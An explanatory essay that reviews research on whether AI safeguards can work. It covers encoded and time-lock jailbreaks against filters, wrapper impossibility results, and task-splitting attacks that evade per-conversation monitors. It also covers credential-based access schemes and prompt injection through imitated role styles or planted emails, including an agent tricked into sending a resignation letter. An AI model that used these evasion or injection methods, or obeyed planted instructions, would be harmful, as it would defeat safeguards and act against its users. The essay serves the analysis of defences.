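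*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, defines the speed gap precisely. If solving the puzzle takes about t steps, the guarantee holds against anything limited to t^ε sequential steps, for some ε below 1. If ε were one half and t a trillion, the puzzle would defeat a filter limited to a million sequential steps. But the definition doesn't fix ε, and the guarantee concerns what happens as puzzles grow, so the theorem doesn't give a figure for how much smaller than its model a real filter can safely be.

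A greater limitation is that the model in step 4 searches the wording of a poem request for hidden bits, which ordinary models don't do. Ball and colleagues construct this model and argue that one such model is enough for their purpose, because an outside body such as a regulator would want a filter that works on any model without access to its internals. That argument is fair for regulators, but the result is less worrying for a company that filters a model it trained itself and has no reason to think the model looks for hidden bits. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore goes further than the theorem, which shows only that some models defeat every fast filter.

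Small filters often let encoded prompts through, even though the attacker has to tell an ordinary model to decode them and the filter can see that instruction. Ball and colleagues tested two filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, first in plain text and then in five simple encodings.

| Filter | Plain prompts that passed | Encoded prompts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 (8 billion parameters) | 34% | 66% to 88%, depending on the encoding |
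| ShieldGemma (2 billion parameters) | 79% | 78% to 92%, depending on the encoding |

These figures count prompts that got past the filter, whether or not a model then gave a harmful answer. But Quanta Magazine also describes work in which Jaiden Fairoze of Berkeley and collaborators disguised forbidden requests with a simple cipher and got answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. A company can train its filter to block such prompts, but the filter will then also block some people who only want help with a puzzle.

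The separate theorem on output filters applies even to filters that run for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues assume that the harm in an answer becomes apparent only later, to someone with much more computing time than either the model or the filter. They then hide the harmful part behind a puzzle that neither can solve. Unlike the disguised answers that Glukhov and colleagues describe, this needs no code agreed between user and model, since anyone willing to do the computing can solve the puzzle. The assumption fits an answer such as a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a firm away from certain clients, but not plain instructions for a crime, which a user can follow at once and a filter can read just as quickly. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

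They conclude that a company must invest at least as many resources in safety as in capability. This is more than the theorem shows. A company could use a small filter for most prompts and run the full model as a second filter on the doubtful ones. It could also monitor the model's internal activity while the model works, since by then the model has decoded the request. The theorem covers neither approach, because it applies only to fast filters that can't see inside the model.

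Paraphrasing a prompt is another possible defence, because new wording would scramble the hidden bits. Ball and colleagues prove that a hidden message can survive some kinds of editing, but only those that a watermark can survive. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as a particular model's work, and no known watermark survives every edit.

### Rewriting every prompt

A wrapper is software that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no wrapper can be continuous, leave safe prompts unchanged, and be complete all at once. Continuous means that similar prompts get similar rewrites, and complete means that the model behaves safely whatever the user types.

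In this framework, every prompt has a score for how badly the model behaves in response, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold. The framework requires that some prompts are safe and others unsafe, that the score varies continuously, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece.

To illustrate the proof, suppose each prompt is a number from 0 to 1, its score is that number, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper has to leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged. Because the wrapper is continuous and these prompts can be arbitrarily close to 0.5, it has to leave 0.5 unchanged too. But a score of 0.5 isn't below the threshold, so the wrapper isn't complete.

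This basic theorem shows only that some prompt scores exactly at the threshold. On the same line, a wrapper could leave every prompt below 0.5 alone and turn every prompt above 0.5 into the one at 0.5. Nothing would ever score above the threshold, yet the wrapper would still count as a failure under the theorem. A developer can make that failure harmless by setting the threshold slightly below the point where real harm begins. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is benign.

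They also prove a stronger result, in which some prompts stay above the threshold after rewriting, but it needs a steepness condition. Starting from the unchanged prompt at the threshold, the score must rise in some direction at a rate greater than

ℓ × (K + 1)

K is the largest factor by which the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the fastest rate at which the score changes along the wrapper's moves. If the score rises faster than the limit set by K and ℓ, the wrapper can't bring down the scores of all the nearby prompts. The example on the line doesn't meet this condition, because ℓ and K are both 1, which requires a rate above 2, and the score rises at a rate of only 1. The condition also fails whenever the wrapper's moves include the direction in which the score changes fastest, which is the direction in which a well-designed wrapper would move an unsafe prompt.

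Bhatt and colleagues tested the stronger result with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They arranged prompts on a grid by how indirectly each one asked for something harmful and how much it appealed to authority. They scored the model's responses and then simulated wrappers that moved prompts around the grid. To meet the steepness condition, they used a smooth wrapper that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that would have made them safer. The theorem predicted that three squares would remain unsafe. Those three and 65 others did, which is unsurprising because the wrapper moved prompts so little in the safer direction. When the researchers simulated wrappers that could make prompts jump from square to square, the number of unsafe squares fell from 66 to none once the jumps were long enough. GPT-5 Mini never scored above the threshold of 0.5, so the theorems didn't apply to it at that threshold.

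A classifier that blocks prompts is also discontinuous, meaning that it may pass one prompt unchanged and refuse another that is almost identical. Bhatt and colleagues therefore exclude hard classifiers and blocklists from their theorem. They also exclude output filters, human review and safety training of the model itself. The theorem thus does not apply to a filter such as Llama Guard when a company uses it to block prompts outright.

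For a finite set of prompts, the paper proves that a wrapper which leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns every unsafe prompt into a safe one must map at least two different prompts to the same prompt. A refusal does this by treating many different attacks alike. A company looking for attackers should therefore examine the original prompts, because the rewritten ones may no longer show signs of an attack. Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified all of the paper's mathematics, so any doubt is only about how well continuous wrappers describe the defences that companies use.

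### Gödel's theorem and the unprovable prompt

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, by NIST senior scientist Apostol Vassilev, appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. It extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem to AI. That theorem shows that any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

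*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) relies on Gregory Chaitin's later form of the theorem, which concerns the length of computer programs. The proof begins with a policy that blocks certain prompts. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. The statement "No program of a billion bits or fewer prints this prompt" must be true of infinitely many of them, because there are only finitely many programs that short and each prints at most one prompt.

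Suppose a checker could verify a proof of the statement for some blocked prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, stops at the first proof the checker accepts, and prints the prompt that proof is about. The program would be short, because it only has to contain some fixed instructions and the number one billion, which takes about 30 bits. A program of far fewer than a billion bits would therefore print a prompt that no such program can print. This is impossible, so the checker can never verify the statement for any prompt.

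Up to this point the argument is Chaitin's theorem, applied to a set of prompts. Vassilev then concludes that, for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it, which doesn't follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter never needs to determine that length. The proof also defines its prompts as ones the policy already blocks.

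The gap is clear with a crude policy of blocking every prompt that contains the word "bomb". Infinitely many prompts contain it, so Vassilev's theorem applies. For many of these prompts, nobody can prove the length of the shortest program that prints them, but a one-line program can still block them all. The policy is poor because people can ask about bombs in other words, but Vassilev's proof doesn't rely on that fact.

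His version for prompts of limited length has another problem. The theorem is supposed to provide a true statement that the checker can't verify. But in one of its two cases, the statement about short programs is false for every blocked prompt, and he still counts the checker's failure to verify it as a success.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) instead uses Gödel's theorem to argue that, in any formal framework rich enough to describe a fully general AI, a system could be safe without anyone being able to prove it within that framework. This would limit what an inspector could certify, but it doesn't imply that a jailbreak exists.

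Vassilev's conclusion may still be true. His paper also argues informally, and more persuasively than in the proof, that language is ambiguous enough for people to hide a harmful purpose in endlessly many ways, and that a finite list of rules won't cover them all. His advice to companies is sound whether or not the theorem supports it. He recommends that they keep searching for new jailbreaks and updating their safeguards until the next jailbreak costs more to find than attackers can afford.

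### What a code runner changes

The encoding and time-lock proofs both assume that a model can follow a long procedure exactly. Language models are unreliable at this on their own. Glukhov and colleagues observed in 2023 that models often made mistakes in arithmetic and might therefore fail to apply the encodings that their theorem requires. A time-lock puzzle is more demanding, since one error in a billion squarings makes the solution wrong. A code runner does this work quickly and exactly, so the assumption is realistic for a model with tools, even though it was doubtful for a chatbot.

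A code runner also lets a model decode material that its filter can't read, because classifiers read text but don't normally run programs. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, describes a demonstration in which an attack used this weakness to take a user's chat history from xAI's chatbot. According to the company, the attack still worked on 19 August, eleven weeks after it had been reported to xAI.

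Bhatt and colleagues argue that tools also make wrappers less effective, because the range of prompts that a wrapper can barely improve may grow exponentially with the number of tools in a chain. However, their proof requires the whole chain to return every safe prompt unchanged, and a browser has to return more than its user's query to be useful.

Tools give the defender another point at which to filter. When a code runner decodes something for the model, a filter can inspect the result before it reaches the model and read the same plain text. This takes much less computing power than having the filter do the decoding itself. It fails if the decoded material is a program that the code runner executes immediately, because the text then never returns to the model. In that case, the defender has to rely on restricting what the code runner can access. Even when the filter can read the decoded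 request, it still has to judge whether the request is harmful.

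## Can a safeguard tell an attacker from a legitimate user?

A company's security engineer and a thief may both want to know whether a flaw in the company's web server would let an outsider read private files. Both can ask a model in plain English, and the same answer would help either of them. Even a filter that detected every encoding attack and interpreted every word correctly would have to decide whether to allow the request without knowing which of them sent it.

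### When attackers can copy the evidence

*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, a July 2026 paper, treats this problem as a game. The safeguard has to decide whether to answer before it can see how the answer will be used. It can judge by the request and the conversation so far, but an attacker can imitate both. The paper proves that when all the evidence can be copied in this way, any safeguard that keeps its answers useful to legitimate users must, in the worst case, give attackers a minimum amount of help.

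Such a floor exists because attackers can choose the kind of request the safeguard answers most often, and that rate can't be lower than the average for legitimate users. An attacker who copies well therefore gets answers at least as often as the average legitimate user. Suppose 60% of legitimate users ask a bare question, which the safeguard answers 70% of the time. The other 40% also describe their job, and the safeguard answers them 95% of the time. Legitimate users then get an answer 80% of the time overall (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.95), while an attacker who describes the same job gets one 95% of the time. To hold attackers to 10%, the safeguard would have to answer every kind of request at most 10% of the time, which would limit legitimate users to 10% as well.

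The paper concludes that useful capability, reliable safety and open access cannot coexist. A company can withhold dual-use help from everyone, give it to everyone including attackers, or restrict who gets it. Anthropic mostly withheld it when it opened Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), the model's protections blocked some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests and switched those users to another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

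The trilemma describes the worst case, in which attackers know what a legitimate user would say and bother to say it. Many won't, so a safeguard that stops the careless ones is still worth having. The argument also applies only to answers that help both sides. Advice to install the latest update, for example, is much more useful to the engineer than to the thief.

### How much the request gives away

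Models do respond to intent when users reveal it. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests them on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same underlying task. The dual-use versions left the most room for improvement, because too many answers included unsafe detail. Excessive caution was seldom the problem, and safe answers were nearly as helpful on dual-use prompts as on benign ones. Requests for explanations and troubleshooting were especially difficult, because an account of how something fails can be just what an attacker needs.

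A benchmark like this can't measure what happens when attackers lie about their purpose, but *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) comes closer. It tested eight models on 150 cybersecurity requests, sometimes sent alone and sometimes sent after a fabricated conversation in which the model had already accepted the same request. One model, MiniMax M2.5, refused a request sent alone but complied when it followed the fabricated conversation. A safeguard that uses the conversation as context may therefore be relying on text the attacker wrote.

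Monitoring a model's internal activity may expose a disguised request, but it is less useful for identifying who is asking. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) used three families of small models to test whether sensors that read this activity could separate harmful requests from benign ones with similar wording. Schwarz describes the sensors as risk detectors, "not context adjudicators". Such a sensor may detect that a request concerns breaking into a server, but the model may have no information about whether the server's owner has given permission.

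Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) summarizes their argument as the claim that safety inherently depends on the context in which someone deploys the model. For example, an email asking staff to open an attached form reads the same whether the attachment is a form or spyware. The model that drafts the email may never see the attachment, but the company's mail system can scan it.

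The model still makes a difference, because one that lacks some piece of dangerous knowledge can reveal less in any context. Tool access also reveals some of the missing context. An agent needs a server's address to scan it, so the company running the agent could ask the user to prove that they control the server. The company has no such opportunity when a chatbot only writes the scanning program, or when the user copies the program from an agent and runs it elsewhere.

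### Harm assembled from harmless answers

So far the attacker has needed one answer that a safeguard might reasonably refuse. In *Position* (2024), the published version of their work on filters, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues describe an attack in which every answer is acceptable. They call it a mosaic prompt. The attacker wants a forbidden result w and knows a structure S that builds it from permitted pieces:

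w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, consists largely of functions that ordinary programs also use. An attacker can request each function in a separate conversation and put them together afterwards. A filter that checks only one conversation can't detect the other requests or the plan that connects them, and the attacker can also spread the requests over several accounts or companies' models.

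The hard part for the attacker is knowing S. A model that will print any letter of the alphabet has, in a sense, supplied the pieces of every forbidden text, but only someone who already has the text can put the letters in the right order. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the danger therefore varies from case to case.

Jones and colleagues showed in June 2024 that an attacker can split a harmful task between two models. Many such tasks combine a hard but innocent part with an easy but malicious one. They had a strong model write ordinary, secure code and a weaker model, which refused less, add a deliberate flaw. In 300 test cases, Claude 3 Opus never produced working code with the flaw on its own, and Llama 2 70B did so about 3% of the time. Together they succeeded in 43% of cases. The gain was smaller with Mistral 7B, which succeeded in 24% of cases alone and 50% with Opus. Another language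 model, GPT-4, graded the results, so the exact figures are uncertain. The strong model wrote only secure code and was not jailbroken in any of these cases.

Those models are long out of date, and newer experiments give the weaker model a larger role. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b direct a team of GPT-5.2 agents on difficult security exercises. Each agent saw only a narrow assignment. The open model solved none of the exercises alone, but 37% to 40% of them as a supervisor. A standard monitor, which judges one conversation at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

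Splitting a task doesn't always help the attacker this much. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), by some of the same researchers, used a much weaker model to divide questions and combine the answers. It found only a modest gain on cybersecurity questions and a larger one on biology. But real attackers already use the method. Brown and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers targeted thirty victims and gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic recognised the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

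### Putting the pieces back together

Brown and colleagues automated that kind of investigation. Their monitor gives each new request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reviews its conversations together to determine whether they belong to one attack. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught split attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitors and added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. This advantage in detection time shrank as innocent traffic grew, which matters because the main comparisons used only 10 or 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one.

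A more pessimistic analysis comes from Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They consider an ideal monitor that remembers every request and knows exactly what each answer would provide. It doesn't know which users will pool their answers, because that happens outside the service. Legitimate users also ask for every piece the attacker needs, and nothing visible distinguishes their requests from the attacker's. If the attacker has one try at each piece, the lowest attack success rate per task that the monitor can guarantee is

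ASR = max{0, 1 − B/D}

B is the average number of legitimate requests that the defender is prepared to block, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task for certain. Blocking one piece is enough to stop a task, so the defender blocks the piece that the fewest legitimate users request, and D is the sum of those requests over all the tasks.

The researchers' own data supply an example. They split 91 harmful programming tasks into 365 pieces and collected 11,393 legitimate requests for the same pieces. D was 1,998, so stopping every task would mean refusing 17.5% of the legitimate requests. A company willing to refuse only 1% of them, or about 114, gets

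1 − 114/1,998 ≈ 0.94

Attackers would still complete a task 94% of the time, against a monitor with a perfect understanding of every request.

The monitor does much better if legitimate users keep accounts it recognises and the attacker has to use new ones. Blocking certain requests from unfamiliar accounts can then reduce the attacker's success rate to zero while refusing about 0.8% of legitimate requests. This advantage shrinks if attackers can retry. In the researchers' calculation, attackers succeed 37% of the time with two attempts per piece and 92% with sixteen. Each refusal helps the attacker learn what gets through, while the defender still doesn't know whether the refused user was an attacker.

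Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, ranging from no defence to a monitor with an exact list of what each request provided. They allowed each policy to refuse at most 1% of legitimate requests for the pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. On unfamiliar kinds of task, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on one attempt against every policy within those limits, and always succeeded within two attempts. One of the policies, an adaptation of Brown's monitor, blocked nothing when held to the limits.

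The two papers disagree less than these results suggest. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary programming and chat sessions, where few people would have wanted the same things as the attacker. Sun and colleagues filled their traffic with requests, most of them generated for the purpose, for exactly the pieces the attacker wanted. When they cut these to one per attacker request, the best policy within the limits held attackers to 40% on one attempt, but the figure rose to 84% with five. Group monitoring should therefore work best when an attack needs something unusual. Neither team had a real company's traffic, so we don't know how often real attacks need something unusual.

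### Adding something attackers can't copy

Sun and colleagues list ways to avoid their result, including reliable links between accounts, payment, and a cost for each new identity. The paper on copyable context proposes a trusted credential, which must be hard to copy and must predict how its holder will use the answer. A fingerprint is hard to copy but doesn't predict how someone will use the answer. A verified job defending a hospital's network is better evidence of that.

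Suppose 90% of legitimate users can obtain a credential and only 2% of attackers can. A company that gives its most sensitive help only to credential holders then serves 90% of legitimate users and 2% of attackers. Without the credential, a company that answered 90% of legitimate requests would also answer at least 90% of requests from attackers who copied them. Reducing the attackers' share to zero would require a credential that no attacker could obtain or borrow.

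*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes how such a system might work. A classifier would assign each answer to a risk category, and the user would receive it only if their credentials matched that category. The title overstates the proposal, which leaves open how to verify users. Companies have since had to settle that question in practice.

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and a limited group of partners. That April it expanded the program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses legitimate security work less often than the standard model and can analyse a program without its source code. According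 to TestingCatalog, individuals apply through ChatGPT and companies through OpenAI's sales staff, and the most permissive tier went first to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* explains that existing members can move up a tier by giving further proof that they are defenders.

OpenAI's application form for Trusted Access for Cyber asks organisations who they are and how they plan to use the models. Applicants must agree to additional identity checks and further questions, even after they have access. OpenAI says on the form that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse, but that together with its other protections they greatly reduce the risk.

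Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026, its Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. By June, about 200 organisations had access, in industries such as power, healthcare and communications, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). A separate Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models for vetted organisations doing authorised security work. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic planned to extend the program to checking and ranking software flaws, and later to include access to Mythos models.

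Liu writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that the two models were identical except that Mythos had more permissive safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic offers the current version, described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. Security teams can also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and life scientists have a separate verification programme.

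A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described Claude blocking defensive work in the morning and Anthropic approving the researcher's application that afternoon. By then Anthropic had learned who was asking, which it could not have learned from a reworded request. Approval within a day is convenient for defenders, but it leaves little time to investigate an applicant who has prepared a convincing story.

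### Who stays out and who gets in

A strict scheme keeps out some defenders. A student, an unpaid maintainer of open-source software or a researcher between jobs may have good reasons to look for flaws but no employer to vouch for them. If a company relaxes its checks to admit them, more attackers will get in too. In the earlier example, easier checks might admit 99% of legitimate users but 10% of attackers. That would be a tenth more legitimate users than before, but five times as many attackers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) calls for advanced capabilities to "reach defenders broadly", but for access to "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

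The loss of open access also lets the companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Axios calls them kingmakers for this reason, and a security firm without access may struggle against a rival that has it. Anthropic has tried to spread the benefits in other ways. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the company was putting Mythos 5 into its security product and starting a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. These measures let people benefit from the model without controlling it directly, but the company still chooses who benefits.

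Credentials do little against mosaic prompts, which split a harmful task into innocuous requests, unless the company also restricts those requests. A request for an ordinary file-handling function won't trigger an identity check, and requiring a check for it would shut out most programmers. Identity checks help more if every account needs one, because an attacker who wants twenty unconnected accounts then needs twenty identities. But users would then lose open access to the whole service rather than to a few sensitive capabilities.

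A dishonest insider passes every check without lying. Someone can have a real job at a security firm and still sell what they find, or use it against a former employer. Verification can't detect that intention, but it lets the AI company attach a name to its logs, so an insider is easier to trace than an anonymous user. This deters people with careers to lose, but probably does much less to deter a spy whose government arranged the job.

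An attacker with a stolen account can pass as its legitimate user. *Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Mimicry-Resistant and Invisible Web Authentication Schemes* (2017) ranks login methods by how much work an attacker still has to do after a credential leaks. A password that the thief can reuse offers no resistance, while a code that expires within two minutes offers some. Even a careful identity check on an applicant protects only as well as the login used afterwards. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic requires the critical-infrastructure organisations it admits to Glasswing to meet strict security controls, which should make such thefts harder. But an attacker may not need to log in if a verified user's agent reads a web page that the attacker has written.

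## Can a model that reads the internet be kept from obeying hidden instructions?

An AI company's identity check on a customer doesn't cover the people who write the web pages and emails that the customer's agent will read. Because the agent has tools, any of those people can attempt a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages among the places where a browser agent may find a stranger's instructions.

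A secretary who opens a letter asking for the boss's tax records knows the boss didn't write it. A language model has to infer where each piece of text came from, and the design of current models makes this difficult.

### One stream of tokens

Before each step of an agent's work, software joins the developer's rules, the user's request, the model's earlier output and the results of every tool call into one sequence of tokens. It marks the source of each passage with special labels called role tags. The developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page that a tool has fetched each have their own pair of tags. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this has separate tags.

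The developer's rules are supposed to outrank the user's request, and the model should use text from a tool as information without following instructions in it. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. But the design of a standard model doesn't enforce it. The model processes tokens inside the tool tags the same way as all others, and only training teaches it to give them less authority.

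In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell examined how well models learn this habit. They wrapped the same passages of web text in five different role tags, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the tag from a model's internal activity. Because the text was the same under every tag, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

The researchers then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The probe for reasoning gave the model's own reasoning an average score of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. The style of the text had the same internal effect as the tags, and it outweighed them when the two conflicted. In four open models, text written in the style of a user still scored between 76% and 88% on the probe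 for user text when it was inside tool tags.

An attacker can't move the tags but can choose the style of the planted text. Ye and colleagues planted fabricated reasoning that imitated the target model's own. An absurd justification for breaking the rules worked about as often as a plausible one, which suggests that the models weren't evaluating the argument. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the imitated style, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 61% to 10%.

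They also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file. The planted command was always the same, but the surrounding text varied and sometimes claimed that the command came from the user. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest on the probe for user text, and 70% of the time when it scored highest.

The probes covered only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the models the researchers attacked date from 2025. In MIT Technology Review's *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* (2026), Ye sees "a real probability" that the problem is fundamentally unsolvable. Florian Tramèr, a security researcher at ETH Zürich who admires the work, says in the same article that leading models are now much harder to attack through prompt injection, but perhaps still not secure enough for highly sensitive uses.

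### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to formally prove this weakness in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They describe an agent's input as a trusted text s, such as the developer's rules, followed by an untrusted text u. An embedding function converts each token into a list of numbers. Standard models use the same function for both texts, so the word "send" starts out as the same list whether a developer or a stranger wrote it.

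Y(s‖u) is the model's probability distribution over possible actions after it reads both texts. The symbol Π picks out the decisions that carry authority, such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory. Pant and colleagues call a model secure if

u ≡ u′ implies ΠY(s‖u) = ΠY(s‖u′)

The sign ≡ means that two texts have the same content. Putting a request into code, or adding meaningless characters to it, must therefore leave the model's decisions unchanged. The paper calls this property semantic-faithful control.

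The argument against it has three steps:

1. The model can't identify sources perfectly. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is ½ × (1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance between the internal representations of the two, which is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. A distance of 0.9 would leave an error rate of 5%.
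2. Untrusted text influences the model's decisions, because a model that ignored the page it was reading would be useless.
3. Training covers a finite number of wordings, but the same content can have endlessly many. Some wording u* therefore lies outside the training data, and neither the training nor the architecture guarantees the right decision there.

The proof depends on the third step, which is correct but modest. Good behaviour on the training examples can't prove good behaviour on every other example, whatever the model is learning. Pant and colleagues then conclude that the property "fails" for u*, but this doesn't follow, because the model may handle u* correctly even though nobody could have certified that beforehand. A separate result in the paper shows, under extra assumptions, that changing the wording will nearly always change the probabilities somewhat. But a change from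 one in a billion to two in a billion would count as a violation while making little difference to security.

The definition also misses much of what people fear from prompt injection, because the theorem is about consistency between wordings and the danger depends on whose instructions the model follows. A model that obeyed every command on every web page, however it was worded, would satisfy the definition, since its decisions would depend only on content. A model that carried out a plain request but refused the same request in code would violate it, even though no stranger would gain anything.

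Pant and colleagues tried five known attacks on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused all five. The attacks changed the length and phrasing of some answers, which confirms that untrusted text affects the output, but the researchers accept that these changes don't violate their definition.

### Why programmers could fix databases

The paper is more useful as a description of what current models lack. NIST compares prompt injection to SQL injection, a database attack that shows what is missing. Many websites use SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a museum's website lets visitors search for an artist, and builds each command by pasting the visitor's text between two quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the text early, and the database will treat whatever follows as part of the command.

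Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database parses the command before the visitor's text goes into the blank. Nothing the visitor types can therefore change what the command does.

Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted content. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since warned against relying on the comparison. David C, one of its technical directors, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a database distinguishes commands from data, so a fix can enforce the distinction, while inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". When a recruiter's model reads a CV with hidden text telling it to approve the candidate,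 no parser has already marked that text as data rather than a command.

David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. The article describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own on their behalf. David C advises developers to make such attacks less likely and less damaging, and says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. Websites suffered a decade of breaches before safer defaults made SQL injection rare, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

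The problem is also harder because people often want agents to act on what they read, whereas an artist's name never needs to act as a database command. A user may ask an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. A rule against following any instructions in fetched text would stop the attack, but it would also prevent this work.

### Separate channels for data

Pant and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't apply to a model built with a stronger separation between trusted and untrusted text. A designer could process the two in separate networks that exchange only limited information, or block untrusted tokens from influencing certain computations. A program outside the model could also decide how tools are used. The model could still be deceived, but the program would restrict what it could do.

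A less drastic design gives every token a permanent label that someone writing a web page can't forge. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE, a method by Zverev and colleagues that embeds instructions and data differently, starting at the model's first layer. "Send" in a web page would then start out as a different list of numbers from "send" in a user's request.

Such a label marks where text came from, but the model must still learn to disregard any commands in a page while reading it closely enough to summarise it. Pant and colleagues make this point about the position of tokens, arguing that even perfect knowledge of the source wouldn't stop untrusted text from affecting the model's decisions. The same objection seems to apply to ASIDE, though they count ASIDE as an example of the separation they want.

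Stricter designs can block a web page's influence on the agent's actions, but they also limit what the agent can do. For example, it couldn't choose a restaurant to book based on reviews it read. To allow that, the designer would have to decide in advance which facts from a page the agent may use in its decisions, which is easier for a booking service than for an assistant that has to handle requests nobody foresaw.

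### What the companies say, and what they do about it

Companies that sell browser agents don't claim to have solved the problem. When Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and said that no browser agent was immune and that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. It still hopes for agents that can do high-value work without significant risk of injection. Anthropic also warns on its help page for Claude in Chrome that browsing "still carries inherent risks".

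Parker (2025) wrote in Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that exposure to untrusted web content makes the model that plans the agent's actions "inherently vulnerable". The following April, Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection wasn't the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

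Opinion had changed little by mid-2026. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, still considered prompt injection an "unresolved problem". That August, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advised businesses to treat whatever an agent reads as untrusted, and called instructions alone "a weak defense". These are predictions and warnings rather than proofs, but those from companies carry some weight because the companies have a commercial reason to be optimistic.

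All three companies nevertheless train their models to resist such instructions. Anthropic plants instructions in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising and refusing them. According to SecurityWeek, Google has fine-tuned Gemini on injections from an automated attacker to teach it to carry on with the user's request. Gavish adds that Google generates variants of each newly discovered attack for further training and testing.

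OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections against its agent. The model tests each injection in a simulator, uses the agent's reasoning and actions to revise it, and tries again. In one attack it found, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against attacks like this one.

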